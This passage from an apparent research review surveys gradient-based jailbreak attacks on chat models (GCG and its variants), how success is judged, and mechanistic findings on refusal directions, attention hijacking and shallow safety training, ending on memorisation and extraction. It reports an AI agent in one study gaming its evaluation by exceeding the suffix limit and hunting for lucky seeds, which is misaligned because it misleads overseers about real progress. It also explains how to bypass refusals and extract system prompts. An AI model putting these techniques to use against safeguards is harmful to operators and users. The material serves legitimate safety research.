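On Vicuna, AutoPrompt got requests answered about as often as GCG did, so GCG's advantage there appears only when the model must produce an exact string. Exact strings should be harder, because a single wrong token counts as failure, whereas many different replies would comply with a request. Yet on Llama-2, GCG succeeded at least as often with strings as with requests, possibly because the prompt in the string test contains no harmful request for the model to refuse.

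### Why a shared suffix beat tailored ones

On Llama-2, GCG found working suffixes for 56 of 100 requests when it fitted a separate suffix to each. A single suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 22 of those and on 84 of 100 new ones. The separate suffixes did worse even though each search could have ended on the shared suffix, so in many of the failed cases a working suffix probably existed and the search didn't find it.

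Zou and his co-authors don't explain the gap, but their procedure suggests some reasons. The shared search used more computation, because once it included all 25 requests, it ran the model 25 times to test each candidate. It also added requests gradually, so it started on each new one with a suffix that already worked on others. And a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't depend on the wording of one of them. The team noticed informally that suffixes trained on several requests and models more often contained readable fragments, including one that resembled an instruction to restate the request after the word "Sure".

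Some later evidence suggests that the starting point matters. Xu and colleagues tested TAO-Attack and I-GCG, a GCG variant by Jia and colleagues, on Llama-2. When every search began from a suffix that had already worked on one easy request, both methods succeeded on 100% of requests. From a fixed start, with up to 1,000 steps per request, TAO-Attack reached 92% and I-GCG 68%.

AutoPrompt's results fit this explanation less well. Its shared search had the same advantages, yet its success rate on Llama-2 fell from 45% with tailored suffixes to 36% with a shared one. Sharing may help only when the search is strong enough to find a suffix that works for many requests. The results may also partly reflect chance, since each shared result depends on a single suffix.

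### Other goals for the same search

The token-forcing loss is not specific to harmful requests. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, to find prompts that made the model swear, make false statements, send the user to a chosen web address, or generate text without stopping. The last would tie up the operator's hardware.

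They write the general problem as

$$\min_{a \in X^n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c_1,\, c_2,\, t)}\big[L(c_1, a, c_2, t)\big],$$

where $a$ is the attacker's $n$ tokens, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the text before and after them, $t$ is the target, and $X$ is the set of permitted tokens. The average runs over many possible contexts. This matters for an attack on the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The attacker wants the model to repeat whatever instructions it has, so the target changes with the context, and the attack tokens have to work as a general command to copy. The search found a sequence of non-alphabetic symbols that did this for arbitrary system prompts, even though the prompts told the model not to reveal them.

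In their simplest experiment, Geiping and his co-authors tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat answer a message with a particular series of random numbers, a harmless target that it normally has almost no chance of producing. With 256 optimised tokens in the message, it produced the series every time. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt and measured how much of the target text appeared in them, so they didn't need a judge. These results are individual successes, so they don't show how often the search would succeed on a fixed list of targets.

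A person could get the same numbers by asking the model to repeat them, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient made a new output possible. The search adds control over the form of the prompt. By restricting $X$, Geiping and colleagues found working prompts without any letters, and others that used only Chinese characters and meant nothing to a Chinese reader. But many of the unrestricted prompts relied on tricks that people had already found by hand, such as switching language or imitating programming commands.

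### How researchers score a jailbreak

The token-forcing loss can be close to zero even when an attack has failed, because a reply can begin "Sure, here is a recipe for bread" without giving a recipe. In tests of GCG, Xu and colleagues saw some replies that opened with the target text and then declined to help. Others only looked harmful, for example by naming a dangerous function in a program and then writing a safe version of it.

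Searching replies for stock refusal phrases catches the first kind of failure but not the second, and it also counts nonsense and off-topic replies as successes. It can also reject a harmful answer because it includes a disclaimer. Xu and his co-authors therefore used the phrase search only as a first filter, then had GPT-4 Turbo assess the remaining replies and people confirm the successes. The later stages remove false successes, but they can't recover a harmful reply that the first filter rejected.

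Judge models make errors, and these distort the measured success rates of weak attacks most. Suppose a judge labels every real success correctly but also labels 10% of failures as successes. An attack that works 5% of the time will then appear to work 14.5% of the time, while one that works 90% of the time will appear to work 91% of the time.

An attack can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured success with a judge built for HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, and also measured how closely replies matched HarmBench's target responses. In one comparison on Qwen2-7B, their changes to an attack raised its success rate from 80.2% to 88.5% but lowered the similarity score from 69 to 62.

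The results for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat depend heavily on the test. The table includes figures from *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), a study of where in the prompt the attack tokens should go.

| Study | Suffix | Requests tested | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One per request | First 100 in AdvBench | Human judgement in unclear cases | 56% |
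| Xu and colleagues | One per request | A selection from AdvBench | Phrase search, GPT-4 Turbo, people | 54% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | One per request | 100 drawn at random from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Zou and colleagues | Shared | 100 new ones from AdvBench | Human judgement in unclear cases | 84% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Shared | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench's judge | 43.7% |

The two shared-suffix results differ by 40 percentage points for what is nominally the same attack on the same model. The experiments used different requests and judges, and Xiao and his co-authors tested 128 candidates per step where the 2023 experiment tested 512. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each difference contributed. A reported improvement therefore means little unless the researchers ran both attacks themselves under the same conditions, rather than copying the baseline success rate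 from another paper.

A test can also understate what an attacker could do if it tries only one position for the attack tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised tokens to go either before or after the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests with the tokens in front and 45% with them behind, while on Mistral-7B the rates were 71% in front and 94% behind. Some failed attacks succeeded when the optimised tokens were moved to the other end of the prompt. For prefixes optimised on Vicuna, counting an attack as successful if it worked in either position raised the success rate from 83% to 99%, though part of any such increase comes from having a second try.

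### Changing the loss and the search

TAO-Attack responds to the scoring problem by changing what the search minimises. With $x$ for the request, $a$ for the attacker's tokens and $y$ for the affirmative opening, its first loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x, a) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, a, y),$$

where $r$ is one of the model's own refusals, collected beforehand, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The first term is the usual token-forcing loss. The second term rewards suffixes after which the model is less likely to open with $y$ and then refuse. Once the opening appears, a second loss penalises whatever the model currently writes after it, to push the search away from replies that only look harmful.

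Xu and colleagues added these changes one at a time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their baseline was GCG with I-GCG's style of target, which includes a statement that the answer is harmful. It succeeded on 55% of requests and took 702 steps on average. Changing the search to rank tokens by direction first raised the success rate to 65% and reduced the average to 620 steps. Removing the statement of harm from the target and adding the refusal term then raised the success rate to 100% in 261 steps, and the second loss reduced the steps to 243. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the search a better target. Each step took somewhat longer than in I-GCG (6.1 or 7.1 seconds, depending on the loss, against 5.7).

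GCG works on a single suffix for 500 steps. BOSS, a method by Xiao and colleagues, uses the same number of steps but starts with ten separate runs of 30, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. It also picks suffixes differently. GCG's average loss can improve because requests that already succeed get even easier, so BOSS first checks how many training requests have a low loss and then gives extra weight to the hardest half.

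With these changes, GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. The gain didn't come only from making more runs. When BOSS made its ten runs but chose which suffixes to continue by the new rule and the final one by average loss, success was 55.0%. When it used the new rule only for the final choice, success was 65.2%. Ordinary GCG's success varied little across three repeats, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which suggests that luck has a limited effect on shared-suffix results.

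There are reasons for caution about these figures. The prompt template that Xiao and his co-authors used also includes a plain-English instruction on how the model should begin its reply, and they give no success rate for the template without a suffix. Shared suffixes computed on Llama-2 worked better on several other models than on Llama-2 itself (79.0% on Mistral-7B, for example), and the written instruction may account for some of that. BOSS also cut the running time from 471 to 195 minutes, which is hard to explain if both methods made the same number of updates and each update took the same amount of computation. The paper also includes a second set of results, with Yi-1.5-9B as the model under attack, in which the standard deviations are placeholders, according to the caption.

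### Thirty-three optimisers on one budget

Each of these papers introduces a method and reports that it outperforms competing methods. *Claudini* (2026), by researchers at institutions including MATS, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London, compares 33 published methods under the same conditions. The attacker must use a 15-token prompt to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Because the targets are random, the attacker can't use tricks that depend on meaning, such as exploiting the word "Sure". The researchers score the result by its loss, so they don't need a judge.

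Every method can use up to $10^{17}$ operations. The researchers estimate that running a model with $N$ weights on $m$ tokens takes $2Nm$ operations. A model with seven billion weights can therefore be run on 25 tokens about 286,000 times, close to the 256,000 tests in a standard GCG attack. Computing a gradient takes twice as many operations as a run, and these count only towards the totals of methods that use gradients.

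The researchers also tried to improve the methods. They used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to make 100 attempts on each of 25 published methods. They also had an AI agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tools to write and run code) read the existing methods and their results, write a new optimiser, test it and repeat the process about 100 times. The table gives the average loss on held-out targets for a selection of methods.

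| Method | How it searches | Five models | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's version 82 | Relaxation | 1.85 | 4.49 |
| Li's I-GCG, tuned | Token swaps | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| GCG, tuned | Token swaps | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| TAO-Attack, without its special losses | Token swaps | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| GCG | Token swaps | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| AutoPrompt | Token swaps | 9.24 | 7.55 |
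| LLS | No gradient | 10.51 | 8.66 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 | 12.15 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 | 10.86 |
| PRS | Random search, no gradient | 12.33 | 9.82 |

(The I-GCG in this table is a method by Li and colleagues that rescales gradients inside the model. It shares only its name with the one that Xu and colleagues tested.)

The size of these losses suggests that they are averages per target token. If so, GCG's 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token, and the agent's 1.85 to about 16%. Making a model produce ten random tokens with a short prompt is much harder than making it produce the sentences in AdvBench, and most published methods fail at it within this budget.

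These results confirm the 2023 finding that GCG searches much better than AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. They also show that relaxation can work, despite the failure of PEZ and GBDA. PGD, a text version of the attack on images, matches GCG. So does ADC, which starts from blends of many tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single token. The agent's best optimiser is a modified ADC.

Tuning GCG's settings improved it as much as switching to TAO-Attack's way of ranking tokens. *Claudini* therefore warns against comparing a new attack with rivals at their default settings, as most papers do. *Claudini* used Optuna to tune every method on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so better settings may exist for other models.

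The agent's advantage is large but varies by model. On held-out targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, version 82 had a loss of 0.27, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned method. The agent's optimisers also did better than every published method at getting harmful requests past an open-weight model built to screen for them. On Llama-2-7B, however, tuned GCG beat every agent-written optimiser in the comparison, even though the agent had spent 44 of its experiments on that model.

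Most of the agent's progress came from recombining known methods. It took ADC, added a mild form of the gradient rescaling from Li's I-GCG, and summed the losses of parallel searches instead of averaging them, so that the step size no longer depended on the number of searches. It then tried 46 variations of the settings, of which version 82 was the best. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random. The best version with this feature had a loss of 0.37 on the development targets, compared with 0.12 for version 82.

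In a separate experiment, the agent started with only GCG and internet access, and its best loss was 2.12, so the result depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. The researchers also had to watch for cheating. In one run, after the agent ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score during development but not on new targets.

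### What the gradient adds over simpler means

The gradient makes a large difference on random targets. In *Claudini*, no gradient-free method had an average loss below 10 with the same budget as the gradient-based methods. On Llama-2, random search reached a loss of 9.82, only slightly better than the 10.4 per token expected from guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

However, that comparison is unfair to random search as a jailbreaking method. PRS comes from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The original method combines random search with a handwritten prompt and a starting suffix chosen for each model, and it only tries to raise the probability of one opening token, such as "Sure". *Claudini* removed all of this to compare the searches alone. Raising the probability of one plausible token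 is much easier than forcing a model to produce ten random tokens, and a search without gradients may be good enough for it.

The random-target test also has a simple solution that needs no gradient. The prompt has room for 15 tokens and the target has ten, so an attacker could include the target in the prompt with an instruction to repeat it. Only one of the agents that the researchers tried, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found something similar. It started the search from a prompt that contained the target, and its loss on held-out targets was 0.04, lower than that of any real optimiser in the study. The researchers excluded this method because they wanted better optimisers, but an attacker who only cares about the output would have no reason to exclude it.

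Language models can also write jailbreaks themselves. In PAIR and TAP, one model proposes prompts in ordinary language, sees how the target responds, and revises them. Xu and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| PAIR | 94% | 90% | 10% |
| TAP | 94% | 92% | 4% |

On Vicuna and Mistral, using the gradient gained at most four points. The two methods probably needed very different amounts of computing, since the paper that introduced PAIR has "in twenty queries" in its title and a GCG attack involves hundreds of thousands of tests. GCG did much better on Llama-2, but Xu and his co-authors ran each method at its recommended settings, so the comparison doesn't show what PAIR could do on that model with thousands of extra attempts. Testing both methods with the same amount of computing would settle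 this.

Handwritten prompts have been tested even less fairly. Zou and colleagues tested a request followed by an instruction to start with "Sure here's". On Pythia-12B, this instruction and GCG suffixes computed on other models both worked almost every time. On the other open-weight models they tried, the GCG suffixes did much better. But a one-line instruction poorly represents what people can write. A better comparison would use prompts that a skilled person had revised for as long as a GCG run takes, which is an hour or more.

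### Differences between models and sizes

Models of similar size vary widely in how easily they can be jailbroken. When Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG with suffixes on five models of about seven billion weights, it succeeded on 94% of requests for Mistral, 91% for Vicuna, 45% for Qwen2.5, 40% for Llama-2 and 11% for DeepSeek. These differences aren't explained by how hard it is to make each model output chosen tokens. In *Claudini*, GCG had a much higher loss on Qwen-2.5-7B (7.62) than on Llama-2-7B (4.15), yet its jailbreak success rates on the two models are close.

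There is little evidence on how model size affects these attacks. Geiping and colleagues also made the 70-billion-weight version of Llama-2 output random numbers, and concluded that scale doesn't solve the problem. In their swearing experiment, one short prompt worked every time on the 7-billion version and another worked 43% of the time on the 13-billion version, but these are single examples. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models too.

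*Claudini* includes one smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on which GCG's loss was only 1.78, compared with 5.04 on Gemma-7B. However, the two models belong to different generations, and a fixed computing budget allows roughly three times as many tests on the smaller one. A fair comparison of sizes would require attacking several models from one family, trained in the same way, with the same number of tests for each. The amount of computation discourages this, because each test requires computation in proportion to the number of weights. Geiping and his co-authors chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 partly because they could attack it quickly, and the same model, released in 2023, was still a standard target in papers from 2026.

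## Measurements inside the model: why the suffixes work

To find out why a suffix of mostly unreadable tokens stops a model from refusing, researchers can record what an open-weight model computes while the suffix is present. They mainly record activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer, and attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. These recordings alone give only correlations, because a suffix changes many numbers at once and most of the changes may have nothing to do with the refusal. To test for a cause, researchers alter one quantity while the model runs and check whether the reply changes too.

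### The refusal direction

A model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and marker, they averaged the lists within each set and took the difference:

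$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gave many candidate directions per model. They kept the one that best switched refusal on and off in trials with separate instructions.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation $x$ its component along $\hat r$, which is $r$ scaled to length one:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is 3. Removing it gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. The rest of the activation stays the same.

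Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. The runs differed only in the intervention, so the intervention caused these changes. The results don't show what the direction represents, and Arditi and his co-authors note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

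An attacker who has the model's weights often doesn't need a suffix, because a permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as removing the direction and requires no gradient. On HarmBench requests, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B, about as often as GCG suffixes computed separately for each request (79.5%). On Llama-2 7B the edit did worse than the suffixes, at 22.6% against 34.5%, although its rate rose to 79.9% without the model's default system prompt.

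### What suffixes do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. Activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, they closely resembled those for harmless instructions. The eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that normally contribute most to the refusal direction also drew less on the instruction and more on the suffix when the adversarial suffix was present. These findings are observational, because the team didn't alter the heads to see whether the refusal returned.

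Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They computed 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models and tried them on requests other than the ones they were made for. For each suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction. With their other measures at average values, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama-2-7B and 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B, but by only 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. How close the new request was in meaning to the original one did little to predict whether the suffix would work.

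These are correlations, and the team had little success using them to strengthen the attack. When they changed GCG's loss to reward the push, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell to about 1% at the strongest ones. A large push usually accompanies success, but optimising for a larger one doesn't reliably produce more jailbreaks.

Suppressing the refusal direction also doesn't necessarily remove the model's information about what the request is about. Arditi and his co-authors note that Andy Zou and others had earlier found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. A later result may explain the apparent conflict. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the template tokens,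 and could influence them separately. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Attention just before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested which later tokens a suffix acts through. They computed 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they then stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they did this to the template tokens just before the reply, but jailbreaks only occasionally failed when they did it to the tokens of the reply.

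They also ran the reverse test, copying the attention results at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This restored the jailbreak in most of 300 pairs, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. The two interventions are good causal evidence that, in this model, most of the suffix's effect passes through a handful of tokens.

To measure the suffix's share of what arrives there, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into contributions $y_T$ from different parts $T$ of the prompt, and computed

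$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The shares add up to one. If the suffix contributes $(3, 2)$ and the request $(1, 0)$, the total is $(4, 2)$ and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had at least 1.5 times the share of other added text, including a handwritten instruction to cooperate. The request's share shrank to almost nothing in some layers. Ben-Tov's team calls this hijacking. Computed suffixes differ from at least one kind of handwritten jailbreak in this respect as well as in how they look.

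The suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The correlation held among failed attacks alone, so it isn't simply a by-product of success. Two interventions suggest that the link is causal. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average percentage of requests that a suffix could jailbreak from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens cut the success rate of existing suffixes from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models.

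### Safety training that fades after a few tokens

Neither account explains why changing the start of a reply should be enough to get a whole harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace this to what safety training changes. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after that training. At each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they measured the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities:

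$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would.

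Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give bread recipes. When asked for one, it opens with "Sure" once in a thousand replies, but 90% of those replies go on to give the recipe. The recipe therefore appears in only 0.09% of replies, and the model would look safe in ordinary testing. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 80% raises the probability of the recipe to 72%, provided it changes nothing else. This is why the token-forcing loss can target just the opening of an answer.

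Qi and colleagues tested the idea by writing the first words of the model's replies themselves. When they started replies from the base Llama-2, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens. They then trained the safety-trained model further, partly on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The rate with five tokens fell to 2.8%. GCG's success rate also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on a second set. Shallow safety training therefore seems to be one cause of the weakness, but suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. The extra training also included ordinary refusals,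 so depth may not account for the whole improvement.

The depth of safety training depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that introduces examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### How the accounts fit together

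The three accounts describe different parts of one process. The model's computation at the last template token determines the first token of the reply. With a plain harmful request, attention heads carry information from the request to that token, activation along the refusal direction rises, and the reply opens with a refusal. With a working suffix, the heads draw on the suffix instead, the activation stays low, and the reply opens by agreeing. Once the reply has opened this way, safety training does little to stop the rest of it.

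The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Ben-Tov's interventions show that the route through the template tokens matters, and Arditi's show that the direction can control refusal. The claim that the captured attention keeps activation along that direction low rests on observations of a single suffix in a 1.8-billion-weight model. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the hijacking amplifies.

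The accounts also disagree on whether a suffix does anything beyond producing an agreeable opening. If it didn't, it would be unnecessary once someone had written that opening into the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this on Gemma2-2B. The prewritten opening worked better with many GCG suffixes than with meaningless filler, and for most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. So the suffix keeps influencing the reply after the first words, and shallow training is only part of the explanation.

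Alignment is "shallow" in the model's behaviour, not in its activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Activations at those markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was clearer the further the reply had gone.

### Is there only one direction?

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicated Arditi's account. It computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. The directions are far from identical, but they have a good deal in common, since random directions in a space this large would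 be nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the effect was almost the same for each. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. Removing one direction can be enough to switch refusal off, even if others are also involved.

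In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) replaced GCG's usual loss with measures of activation along the refusal direction, either at one layer and token or across all layers and tokens. They tested the suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat after 200 optimisation steps.

| Condition | Replies without a refusal phrase | Harmful according to HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
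| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Direction suppressed at one layer and token | 84% | 4% |
| Direction suppressed everywhere | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed by intervention | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and his co-authors suggest from the phrase counts that refusal may be spread across the network, though they allow that the broader loss may simply give the search more information to use. The judge's figures don't support either explanation, because they put the narrower suffix slightly ahead. A second judge, Llama Guard, put the broader one ahead by 9% to 6%. With only one suffix per method, gaps this small could be chance. The phrase count is also unreliable here, because it scored 39% of replies as successes when there was no attack.

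Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Removing the direction by intervention often produced harmful answers, while suffixes computed to suppress it almost never did. An intervention leaves the rest of the activation intact, but a suffix can only act through the input and disturbs much else, so it can remove the apology without producing an answer.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found signs of this disturbance in Llama-3-8B. They computed suffixes that suppress the refusal direction while evading a detector, then measured the prompts' alignment with that direction at several layers. The alignment matched that of neither harmful nor harmless prompts, and it was inconsistent from layer to layer. Arditi's suffix had made harmful requests look harmless, so that resemblance may not hold for every suffix. But the unusual objective of Derya and Sunar's search may have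 produced the odd alignment.

Cakar's team also reports that the attack success rate on Gemma 3 models fell from 58% at one billion weights to zero at 12 billion, and speculates that refusal is more distributed in larger models. Those tests used a different attack, one that targets the output. They counted refusal phrases and did not measure activations, so they provide no evidence about the geometry of refusal. Arditi's interventions worked on models of up to 72 billion weights.

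### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested the refusal direction in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, it complied with 39% of the requests. When they steered it with the reasoning deleted, it complied with 70%. When it wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94%. With that new reasoning in place but the steering switched off, it still complied with 48%.

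The direction therefore still has a causal role, but the decision also depends partly on the written reasoning, which can move the model back towards refusing. A suffix stays in the prompt while the model reasons, so the 94% case may be the closest comparison. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test suffixes, and a suffix is weaker than direct steering.

Other measurements suggest that the end of the reasoning can matter as much as the end of the prompt. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a score that predicts refusal from a model's activations. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the score drops abruptly as the reasoning finishes, while in Phi and Qwen3-thinking it drops little or even rises. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) links longer reasoning to a weaker refusal signal and reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning might therefore undo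 or reinforce the effect of a suffix that captures attention at the template tokens. The suffix measurements described here can't show which happens, because they come from models of at most 13 billion weights that answer immediately.

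## Extraction experiments with known training text

Researchers who test extraction on known training passages use several rules for deciding when a matching output counts as memorisation, and the same passage can count as memorised under one rule but not another.

### Definitions of memorised text

The most common rule uses the passage's true beginning as the prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if somewhere in the training data a $k$-token prefix $c$ comes directly before $s$, and

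$$M(c) = s.$$

Here $M(c)$ is the text the model generates after $c$ with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If a training document contains "The museum opens at nine and closes at five", the tester enters the first five words and checks whether the model generates the rest. Later papers call this discoverable memorisation.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of a single token. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a passage except one, where it gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.45. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, but a chatbot that samples from the probabilities would produce the whole passage in 40% of its replies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore allow for repeated sampling. If $q$ is the probability of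 producing the exact continuation in one attempt, the passage is $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable when

$$1-(1-q)^n \ge p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

In the example, at least one of five attempts succeeds with a probability of 92%. A passage with $q = 0.01$ needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success and 459 for a 99% chance. Greedy decoding with $n = p = 1$ is equivalent to the older rule.

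Both rules assume that the tester has the true prefix, which an attacker often lacks. Nasr and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that allows any prompt. A training passage $y$ is extractably memorised if an attacker without access to the training data can find a prompt $x$ for which the model's output $M(x)$ is $y$. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues object in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) that $x$ could contain the whole of $y$ and an instruction to repeat it, so any passage would qualify if the model is good at repeating.

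Counterfactual memorisation, defined by Zhang and colleagues, deals directly with whether training on the passage made the difference:

$$\text{mem}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \ni y}\big[S(A(D), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D' \not\ni y}\big[S(A(D'), y)\big].$$

$A(D)$ is the model that results from training on data $D$, and $S$ measures how well that model does on the passage $y$. The first average covers training sets that include the passage, and the second covers sets that don't. Computing these averages requires training many models, which takes too much compute when the models are large. Experimenters instead approximate the second average by testing another model that wasn't trained on the passage, or by testing the same model on similar text that it wasn't trained on.

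### Model size, repetition and context

Carlini and colleagues measured discoverable memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. The team drew roughly 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile and gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each. They counted a sequence as extracted only if the model wrote those 50 tokens exactly.

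A tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. For the largest model, the rate was 33% with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. The rate also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, although the models reproduced some sequences with only a few copies. These percentages don't apply to the Pile as a whole, because the team deliberately picked many heavily repeated sequences. The team estimated that the 6-billion-weight model memorised at least 1% of the whole collection.

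A large model might complete a passage because the passage is easy to predict, even if the model hasn't memorised it. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its rate didn't grow with model size. Most of its successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Predictability therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's results.

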